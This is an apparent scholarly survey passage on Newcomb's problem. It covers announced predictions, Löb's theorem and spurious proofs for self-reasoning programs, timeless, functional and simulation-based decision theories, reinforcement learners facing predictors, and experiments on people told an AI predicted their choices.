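Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the money is, so causal dominance rules out both left-handed options. Spencer and Wells think the agent should still use her left hand.

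A two-boxer might object that this is just the one-boxer's appeal to who gets rich. Spencer and Wells reply that in Newcomb's problem one-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in a room with only $1,000, so the difference in wealth reflects luck in their surroundings. In the button case everyone chooses in a room that offers $105 in all, so left-handers do better because they choose better.

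The first part of this reply resembles what Ahmed, in a later article, calls the "opportunity defence", the claim that two-boxers who made a thousand never had the opportunity to make more. He argues that anyone who accepts the usual claims about Frankfurt cases cannot use it. In these cases, a device would force a person to act in a certain way if he were about to do anything else, but he acts that way on his own and the device does nothing. Advocates of these cases say that the device deprives him of alternatives. The connection is presumably that they judge whether he had alternatives by what would have happened if he had been inclined to choose differently. By that standard, a two-boxer did have the opportunity to become a millionaire, since the Predictor would have noticed the different inclination.

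A causal decision theorist can keep to her view in the button case too. If she thinks each box equally likely to contain the $100, a right-handed press is worth $55 to her and a left-handed press only $50. Pressing with her left hand costs her $5 wherever the money is. But she cannot settle on a particular right-handed press with confidence, just as the traveler in Death in Damascus cannot settle on a city.

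Spencer and Wells base their theory on this instability. The actual value of an option is the value of what would result if the agent chose it. They hold that an agent must choose the option with the highest actual value if it can know which option that is and could still know this on the supposition that it chooses that option. Nobody can meet this condition in the button case. By this rule, the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. It does not know whether two-boxing would yield $1,000 or $1,001,000, but it knows that two-boxing would yield more than one-boxing, and it still knows this if it supposes that it will take both.

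This argument works equally well at r = 0.99 and r = 1, provided the Predictor could have been wrong. It fails if the Predictor is infallible, because the agent can no longer assume that the opaque box would hold the same amount whichever choice it made. To resist the argument when the Predictor is fallible, one-boxers have to deny that an agent ideally ought to maximize actual value. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that the agent ideally ought to maximize instead what it would expect from an option if it knew every fact on which its choice provides no evidence. They reply with a case in which a predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and an envelope holds $40. If the money is in box A, they think it obvious that the agent ideally ought to take box A, but by Ahmed's standard it ought to take the envelope.

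### Announcing the forecast

A perfect Predictor runs into a different limit if it has to tell the agent what it has forecast. Agents may respond to the announcement in four ways:

| The Predictor announces | Contrary agent | Obliging agent | Firm one-boxer | Firm two-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one | Takes both |
| Two-boxing | Takes one | Takes both | Takes one | Takes both |

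If f(x) is what the agent does on hearing the forecast x, the announcement is correct only if f(x) = x, that is, if x is a fixed point of f. The obliging agent has two fixed points, so either announcement will come true. Each firm agent has one. The contrary agent has none, so the Predictor cannot announce a correct forecast, however skilled or well informed it is.

Defying a prediction does not require free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simple machine that outputs 1 if it receives the prediction 0, and 0 if it receives the prediction 1, and points out that determinism is no obstacle to building it. It is logically impossible to feed a working device of this kind a correct prediction of its output. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst asks what would prevent a being from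 doing so if it knew all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, and could calculate without limit. Imprecise measurement would not explain the failure, because one can build a device that small measurement errors do not affect. Dorst's answer is that the laws are only a summary of everything that ever happens, including what the device will do, so nobody with such a device in their future can already know them.

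Dorst notes that an observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because the device could never receive the observer's prediction. The closed opaque box has much the same effect in Newcomb's problem. The Predictor's forecast is a physical fact in the agent's own world, but it cannot affect the agent's choice while the box stays shut.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that people can be unpredictable even if their behavior is fully determined. On his account, someone who wants to avoid prediction, and has the same information and computing power as the predictor, can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both have time to finish. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's work. Each may have enough time against some opponents,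 but that doesn't mean both can have enough time against each other.

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, draws a more general conclusion from a similar case. A machine predicts people's acts with 99 percent accuracy as long as they do not see its predictions. When Bob learns what probability someone has given to his doing something, he does it if the probability is below 50 percent and does not if it is 50 percent or higher. Askell shows that it cannot all be true that the machine predicts every process correctly, that Bob always defies the prediction he receives, and that he receives the machine's prediction. She suggests that if agents are free to choose, a predictor will not always be able to predict them, even with full information and no randomness in how they decide. Her claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis, since it allows many correct predictions, but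 it also covers predictions by other people.

The example supports a narrower claim than this. The researchers could show Bob a prediction that he will turn left and write "right" in a sealed envelope. The sealed prediction would be correct, though Bob is as free and rebellious as before, but they could not show him a correct prediction. The same limit applies to Ismael's machine, which does not deliberate, so the limit seems to come from feedback rather than freedom or deliberation. Askell has a better case against Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to reason from how likely one is to do something. If Bob enjoys proving predictions wrong, his belief about what he was going to do gives him an ordinary reason to do something else.

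A forecaster can often publish a correct forecast even though people react to it, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Suppose that a candidate's supporters become complacent when the polls look good, so that a published forecast of vote share s leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.5s. A forecast of 60 percent would produce a vote of 50 percent, but a forecast of 53.3 percent would be correct. A correct forecast exists whenever the vote responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. This follows from the theorem that Arntzenius uses to show that deliberation has a resting point. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster still has to know how people will react.

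No forecast announced to Bob can be correct, because his response jumps at 50 percent. If he instead performed the act with probability 1 − x on hearing a forecast of x, an announced forecast of 50 percent would be correct. But that forecast would be of little use to Newcomb's Predictor, which has to decide whether to put the million in the box.

### Seeing the million

Making the opaque box transparent announces the forecast without a word. If the million is visible, the Predictor forecast one-boxing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that some versions of this problem are not well defined, because an agent that takes one box if and only if the million is missing will always prove the Predictor wrong. Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by forbidding agents to follow such a rule. MacDermott and colleagues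 instead change what the Predictor forecasts. It puts the million in if and only if it expects the agent to take one box upon seeing the million. With a perfect Predictor, the two versions work out as follows:

| Agent | Million present if the agent will one-box | Million present if the agent would one-box on seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | No correct forecast exists | Box empty; takes one, wins $0 |
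| Obliging | Full ($1,000,000) or empty ($1,000), both correct | Box full, wins $1,000,000 |
| Firm one-boxer | Box full, wins $1,000,000 | Box full, wins $1,000,000 |
| Firm two-boxer | Box empty, wins $1,000 | Box empty, wins $1,000 |

In the revised version, every agent has exactly one correct forecast, because the Predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if it saw the million and does not need to know what the agent will actually see. The contrary agent now does worst of all. It would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the Predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and leaves the $1,000 behind.

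The revision makes the problem coherent but doesn't settle what to do in it. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that with a 99 percent reliable predictor, evidential and causal decision theorists, who both take two boxes once they can see the million, can expect $11,000. They calculate that an agent that committed itself beforehand to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the million could expect $990,010. Under some theories, the agent should therefore choose the best rule for the whole problem, ignoring what it has already seen, and take one box even when it can see what both contain.

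If an agent is certain that the Predictor is never wrong (r = 1) and sees the million in the box, it must be certain, before choosing, that it will take one box. It can take both only by giving up its certainty about the Predictor. If the box is closed, the same certainty makes the agent's credence that the million is there equal to its credence that it will take one box, but that credence can be anything from 0 to 1.

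An agent that knows its choice has been predicted, but not what the prediction is, cannot deliberately defy it. Even a contrary agent will do something while the box is closed, and a prediction of that act can be correct. The exception is an agent that can work out the prediction for itself. Askell remarks that Bob could be his own prediction machine, in which case keeping the box closed would not help. He would then fail either to predict his choice or to defy the prediction, and if Lewis and Richardson are right about how long such calculations take, he may never finish the prediction.

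## How programs, learning systems and people reason when they are predicted

Askell's suggestion that Bob might be his own prediction machine is easier to examine with programs, because a program can have access to its complete source code. If a program works out what it will do before acting, its other options become impossible, but it still has to calculate what they would have paid. An evidential decision theorist who is certain of taking one box divides zero by zero when calculating the expected payoff of taking both. In formal logic, the problem is that anything follows from an impossible supposition.

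### How a program can prove that $10 is worth nothing

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one of its examples, a program can take $5 or $10. The program has its own code and the rule that it gets whatever it takes. It searches all proofs up to some very large length in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if the program takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

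This seems safe, since the correct values are x = 5 and y = 10. But let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", and suppose that S has a proof:

1. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the second half of S is also true.
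4. S is therefore true.

Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S". That appears to leave open whether S is provable. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, it does not: any system of this kind that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. So the proof exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5. (The search has a length limit, but a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the limit is large enough.)

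Löb's proof uses a sentence L that reads "if L is provable, then S". L can refer to itself by the same copying technique that gives a program access to its own text. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can derive S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and then by assumption S is true. This conclusion is L itself, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and S follows.

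In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether "This sentence is provable", which resembles "This sentence is true", is provable. Löb's theorem also answers this question. The sentence is provable, and so it is true.

Proofs like the proof of S are called spurious, although they contain no error. The program never takes the $10, so S and "if the program takes the $10, it gets $10" are both true. The fault is in using a logical "if" to compare acts, because it makes every claim about the result of an unperformed act true.

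The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor runs the program's code to see what it will choose, so that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The program takes both boxes if it can prove "two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing", and otherwise takes one. By the same argument, it finds a proof, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It does so because it proved something about an act it was never going to perform, not because two-boxing dominates.

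### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to have the program look, before it compares payoffs, for a proof that it will not perform some act, and to perform that act if it finds one. S implies that the program gets $0 if it takes the $10, while the payoff rule implies that it gets $10, so together they imply that it does not take the $10. Adding a few lines to a proof of S would therefore prove that the program will not take the $10. If the preliminary search is long enough to find this extended proof, the program will take the $10, and Peano arithmetic will have proved something false. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof of S is short enough for the program to find, and the program takes the $10 for the right reason.

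This rule builds Levi's weak thesis into the program, because the program can never prove, before choosing, that one of its options is closed. However, the program then depends on its axioms being consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself. Demski's "Troll Bridge" example shows how this can go wrong. A troll will destroy a bridge if the program crosses it and the axioms are inconsistent. The program crosses if it can prove that crossing is the better choice, or if it can prove that it will not cross. Suppose it could prove that crossing ends in a fall. It would then cross only if it had also proved something that contradicts this or its own behavior. If it did cross, the axioms would therefore be inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So a proof that crossing ends in a fall would make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.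 The program therefore does not cross, although the bridge would have held.

Occasional random acts are a simpler repair. If the program chooses at random 1 percent of the time, each act has a positive probability and a well-defined average payoff. The program then takes the $5 in one choice out of 200, which costs it only 2.5 cents per choice on average. A more serious problem is that the payoff from a random act may differ from the payoff from a deliberate one. Suppose the program normally takes one box, and the Predictor forecasts its normal choice but not the random exceptions. On the rare occasions when the program takes both boxes, it finds $1,001,000. It would be wrong to conclude that it should always take both, because if it did, the Predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

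A third option is for the program to be uncertain about its own output. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as the computation continues. They behave like prices in a betting market that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. A program can then have an act-credence of 0.7 even though its code already determines what it will do. But the method needs an enormous amount of computation, and its guarantees concern the long run. If the program almost never takes the $10, little constrains its estimate of what the $10 would pay, so designers may have to bring back random acts.

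### Separating what an agent believes from how it decides

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent called Alice into two parts. Emma forms Alice's beliefs by the rules of probability, and Dan makes her decisions. If Emma were certain what Dan would do, she could not evaluate his other options. Hoang therefore assumes that she always gives each option some probability. Even if she inspected Dan thoroughly a few seconds ago, he might have changed slightly since.

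In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the Predictor has all of Emma's data and more. It uses this data to calculate a probability ω that Alice will take one box, then fills the opaque box with that probability. Hoang proves that the better choice, by Emma's estimate, depends on how much more she thinks the Predictor knows. She prefers two-boxing if she thinks it knows nothing more about Dan than she does, and one-boxing if she thinks it knows nearly everything.

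With the usual payoffs, one can work out from this set-up that one-boxing is ahead by

1,000,000 × Var(ω) / (p(1 − p)) − 1,000 dollars,

where p is Emma's credence that Dan will take one box and Var(ω) is the variance of ω, a measure of how unsure she is about what the Predictor calculated. For p = 0.5:

| What Emma thinks ω might be, with equal chances | Var(ω) | Lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
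| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0001 | −$600 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | $39,000 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.25 | $999,000 |

An agent can know a lot about its own procedure and still carry out the evidential calculation. But the closer its knowledge of itself comes to the Predictor's knowledge of it, the less it can learn from its choice about what is in the box. Huttegger reached a similar conclusion by letting the agent learn about its own motives. Hoang's agent does not need to learn anything while it deliberates, and the Predictor needs only a modest advantage over the agent for the calculation to favor one-boxing.

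Hoang also describes a problem in which an agent must expect to choose badly. There are n closed boxes, and the Predictor knows Emma's credence that Dan will take each of them. It puts a prize in the first box for which her credence is 1/n or less. Emma can work out which box this is, but she thinks there is at most a 1/n chance that Dan will take it. With ten boxes, she is at least 90 percent sure that he will choose wrongly. Telling him where the prize is doesn't help, because if she expects him to listen, her credence that he will take that box rises above 1/n, and the Predictor would put the prize in another box.

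Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee that an agent makes the choice that looks best by its own beliefs. He notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, avoids this problem only because its environment cannot respond to AIXI's uncertainty about itself. The result is less relevant to the original Newcomb problem, where the Predictor forecasts a choice rather than reacting to a credence, and two-boxing dominates.

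### Choosing the output of a shared computation

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), an agent treats its decision as the output of a computation and compares the possible outputs. If the Predictor runs the same computation, the output determines both the forecast and the act. The agent works out everything that depends on the output being "one box", then does the same for "both boxes". The resulting payoffs match those given by evidential decision theory.

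Evidential and timeless decision theory can still disagree about the smoker who may carry the cancer gene. A simple evidential calculation can recommend that she quit. Timeless decision theory permits her to smoke because it holds the gene fixed, since the gene does not implement her decision procedure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that theories of this kind are often meant to recommend one-boxing while avoiding alleged mistakes such as telling the smoker to quit.

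Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of a function that assigns an act to each possible observation. An agent that can see the million considers what the function should output for that observation, because the Predictor used the same function to decide whether to fill the box. Neal cites Yudkowsky and Soares as examples of people who would take only one box even when both are transparent.

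Both theories have difficulty saying what would be true if a computation had a different output. If the code outputs "one box", then "the code outputs 'both boxes'" is as false as "7 is even", and any conclusion follows from it in ordinary logic. The spurious proof arose this way. Yudkowsky represents the output as a point in a causal diagram, sets its value by hand, and changes only what depends on it. This method works once someone has drawn the diagram, but it does not determine which facts depend on the output.

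The diagram is easy to draw for a Predictor that runs the agent's code. It is much harder to draw for the realistic Predictor that Neal describes, which sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then forecasts from what other people in the same category chose. Some of those people may have reasoned much as the agent does, and some may have reached the same choice in a different way. Functional decision theory favors one-boxing only if enough of their choices count as outputs of the agent's own computation, and there is no agreed test for that.

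### An agent that may be the Predictor's simulation

A causal decision theorist can also take one box, without supposing anything impossible, if the Predictor works by simulating her. An accurate simulation would have the same thoughts, so she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the Predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

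Cooper and colleagues give the calculation for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If she is the simulation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If she is real, it is worth $1,000 less. Her expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1,001.

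The argument for taking one box because one may be a simulation assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to get the money. A simulation that cared only about its own winnings would have no reason to prefer either choice. The assumption is natural for a program whose goal is fixed in its code, but less so for a person who has just realized that she may be a simulation. Neal adds that the argument relies on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that functions like a mind has experiences. He thinks only simulation could make the Predictor nearly perfect, and that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. He would take both boxes if the Predictor instead relied on sorting people into categories.

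If the Predictor makes more mistakes, the agent has to decide how to divide her credence between being real and being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a Predictor that is 75 percent accurate because it tosses a coin to choose its method. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows the simulation's choice. The agent therefore faces the boxes once on heads, for real, and twice on tails, first as a simulation and then for real. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at 1/2, so their credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to all three occasions, so theirs is 1/3.

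Both rules recommend one-boxing with the usual amounts. They come apart if the transparent box holds, say, $400,000:

| Rule | Credence in being the simulation | Expected gain from filling the opaque box | Expected loss from leaving the $400,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $250,000 | $300,000 | Both boxes |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $333,333 | $266,667 | One box |

An agent who could commit herself in advance would take one box, since one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $650,000. A thirder also takes one box. According to a result by Piccione and Rubinstein that Cooper and colleagues build on, a causal decision theorist who generalizes thirding can always follow the plan that is best in advance, as long as her choice affects things only through exact copies of her.

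Cooper and colleagues extend the result to cases without literal copies, provided the other party's behavior changes smoothly with the agent's own policy. If it changes in sudden jumps, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning these credences works. Where the method does work, it shows that a causal decision theorist can accept the best plan, but she may also be able to accept worse ones.

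In the simulation argument, unlike in timeless decision theory, no agent controls both the forecast and the payout. A simulated agent affects only the forecast, and a real one affects only the payout. The argument therefore uses ordinary causal reasoning, and its unusual feature is that the agent doesn't know whether she is simulated or real. The argument gives her no reason to take one box if she is sure that the Predictor only looked at her school record.

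### Learning by trial and error

Many programs choose by learning from experience rather than by applying a theory. A reinforcement learning program tries out acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. A value learner keeps an estimate of each act's average reward and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value learners in environments that respond to the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act.

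In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The Predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability that the learner's policy gives to one-boxing:

| Policy's probability of one-boxing | Average reward for one-boxing | Average reward for two-boxing | Learner's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
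| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing always pays 5 more, so the learner does it more and more often, and its average reward falls from 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for all its acts, the policy must be ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this problem. The learner follows the same path as Skyrms's causal deliberator, but it actually loses money because the Predictor refills the box in every round.

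The conclusion depends on what the Predictor responds to. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of the problem, the Predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the Predictor does not foresee. An ordinary learning model then describes the situation correctly. A value learner that played many rounds against such a Predictor, with 99 percent reliability, would find the opaque box full nearly every time it took only that box, and would learn to one-box. A learner that stops exploring early may also keep one-boxing, because it never discovers what two-boxing would pay.

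Bell and colleagues' example of self-driving cars has the same structure. Suppose a trial has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. If other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, the trial may favor careful driving. But once people know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, in which case the trial will have overstated the benefits.

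Bell and colleagues proved a theorem about Newcomb's problem and ran simulations on other problems. In an altered Death in Damascus, the traveler gets 5 rather than 0 if Death finds her in Aleppo, and the only ratifiable policy is to go there with probability 2/3. The simulated learners reliably found this policy when they reduced their random exploration slowly enough. The learners also played a version of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies their probabilities, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. There they kept cycling between moves. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners never settle, but have not proved it.

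The learner does badly in Newcomb's problem because it assigns values to acts while treating its policy as fixed. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that assigns values to whole policies. The program uses infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by its worst expected result across those hypotheses.

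In one Newcomb test of a program, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. If a policy one-boxes (takes only the opaque box) with probability p, a Predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. At α = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. At α = 0.5, they earn $5 and $6. The two policies earn the same at α = 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

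Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoff matrix and the Predictor's accuracy, so, as they acknowledge, it had nothing to learn. The test confirms that the program can find the best policy once it has a formula connecting its policy to the forecast, but not that it could discover from experience that it is being predicted. They also claim that it takes one box "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential decision theorist. The results cannot support this, because with these payoffs the evidential calculation switches to one box at the same accuracy, 0.55.

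### People who believe that a machine has predicted them

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports an experiment in which 40 people first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 or nothing. The participants read that, so far, 92 percent of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. On these figures, one-boxing yields an average of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the participants took only Box B.

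Shafir and Tversky attributed the choice to take one box to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome although they do not really believe they can. They had found that some people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they do not know the other player's move, but defect when they know it, whichever move it is. This explanation may be right for some of the one-boxers, but anyone who believed the figures and reasoned evidentially would also have taken one box, so magical thinking is not needed to explain the result.

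Neal doubts that the participants faced a real Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and people had little time or reason to think carefully. Ahmed has suggested that the participants believed the program had detected their initial inclinations. They would then already have known the relevant inclination, so taking both boxes would have been rational even under evidential decision theory. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

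Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the first two, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI had predicted their choice and that its prediction determined what was in Box B. For others, a random device determined this. Everyone had to pass a comprehension check, and nobody learned how accurate the AI was supposed to be. In the third study, participants read stories instead of playing for money. One was about a company that had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they had to say whether they would accept another interview. The percentages choosing one box, or its equivalent in the stories, were:

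| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Prediction by a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2, no interaction beforehand (601 people in all of study 2) | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| 2, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| 3, stories (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

People are more likely to give up a sure reward when they believe their choice has been predicted. The effect was somewhat larger when the predictors were human experts, so it is not specific to AI. In the second study, it made no difference whether participants had first chatted with a language model, which asked about their last expensive purchase and ended by telling them it knew what they would do.

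It is less clear that these people were reasoning evidentially. With $1 and $3 in the boxes, the evidential calculation favors one-boxing only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study's AI groups estimated that it would match their choice about 62 percent of the time, in which case one-boxing would pay $1.86 on average and two-boxing $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so greater confidence in the AI does not explain why some took one box. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also expected to act as they had anticipated. Their best statistical model mixes causal and evidential reasoning, but fits only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone.

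Some participants' explanations suggest other reasons. One thought the AI would predict caution, so did the opposite and took only Box B. If the AI had predicted two-boxing, Box B would have been empty and this participant would have won nothing. Beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with people's choices, which is surprising if people take one box because they feel the prediction leaves them no alternative. People who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box, so ignorance of the technology does not obviously explain one-boxing either.

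In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. People predicted to two-box gradually took one box less often, although 30.6 percent still did so in the last round. Among those predicted to one-box, the rate stayed about the same, even though taking both boxes would have paid $4 instead of $3 every time. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent over the five rounds, even though the AI's predictions never changed. An observer who looked only at its record might have thought that it was learning about the players.

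Neither pair of researchers had a predictor that worked. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly classified 70 percent of their one-boxers and 71 percent of their two-boxers from the earlier answers, but they had chosen the rule to fit those same 40 people. Neal explains how a real predictor could use categories of people. Suppose that 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and 20 percent to a category in which 55 percent do. If the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one, it correctly classifies 77 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

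People's choices may depend on how accurate they think the Predictor is, so Neal would tell a sample of people that its accuracy is R, observe what they do, and calculate what accuracy the Predictor could actually achieve. If this is lower than R, he would repeat the process with new people and a smaller R until the two agree. The early rounds would require lying to participants, which Neal concedes would take "flexible ethical principles", but later participants would face a Newcomb problem in which everything they were told was true.

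### What choices and winnings can show

These experiments are some evidence against Maitzen and Wilson's claim that nobody understands Newcomb's problem, because participants passed a comprehension check and many cited the prediction to explain their choice. The experiments cannot show what act-credences people have while deliberating. Naito and Shirado asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy only after they had chosen, and an estimate of r does not determine p.

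A single choice is also weak evidence of how someone reasoned. Someone may take one box because they made an evidential calculation, adopted a policy, think they may be a simulation, or are trying to outwit the machine. Changing the numbers in the problem would help distinguish some of these reasons. With the payoffs Naito and Shirado used, an evidential reasoner who cares only about expected winnings should switch from two boxes to one as the stated accuracy rises past two-thirds. A causal decision theorist should take both boxes at any accuracy, and someone trying to outwit the machine might take one at any accuracy.

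Even a complete record of people's reasons would not settle which choice is rational, and neither would a record of their winnings. Neal illustrates this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the Predictor forecasts only what most people in a population do, and then fills everyone's opaque box or nobody's. Take two populations of equal size, one with 80 percent one-boxers and one with 20 percent:

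| | One-boxers' average winnings | Two-boxers' average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Population with 80 percent one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Population with 20 percent one-boxers | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both populations combined | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each population, but one-boxers do better in the combined figures. Someone who doesn't know which population she belongs to, and regards herself as typical, can treat her own choice as evidence of which one it is. An evidential decision theorist will then go by the combined figures and take one box. A causal decision theorist will take both, because her choice cannot move her from one population to the other.
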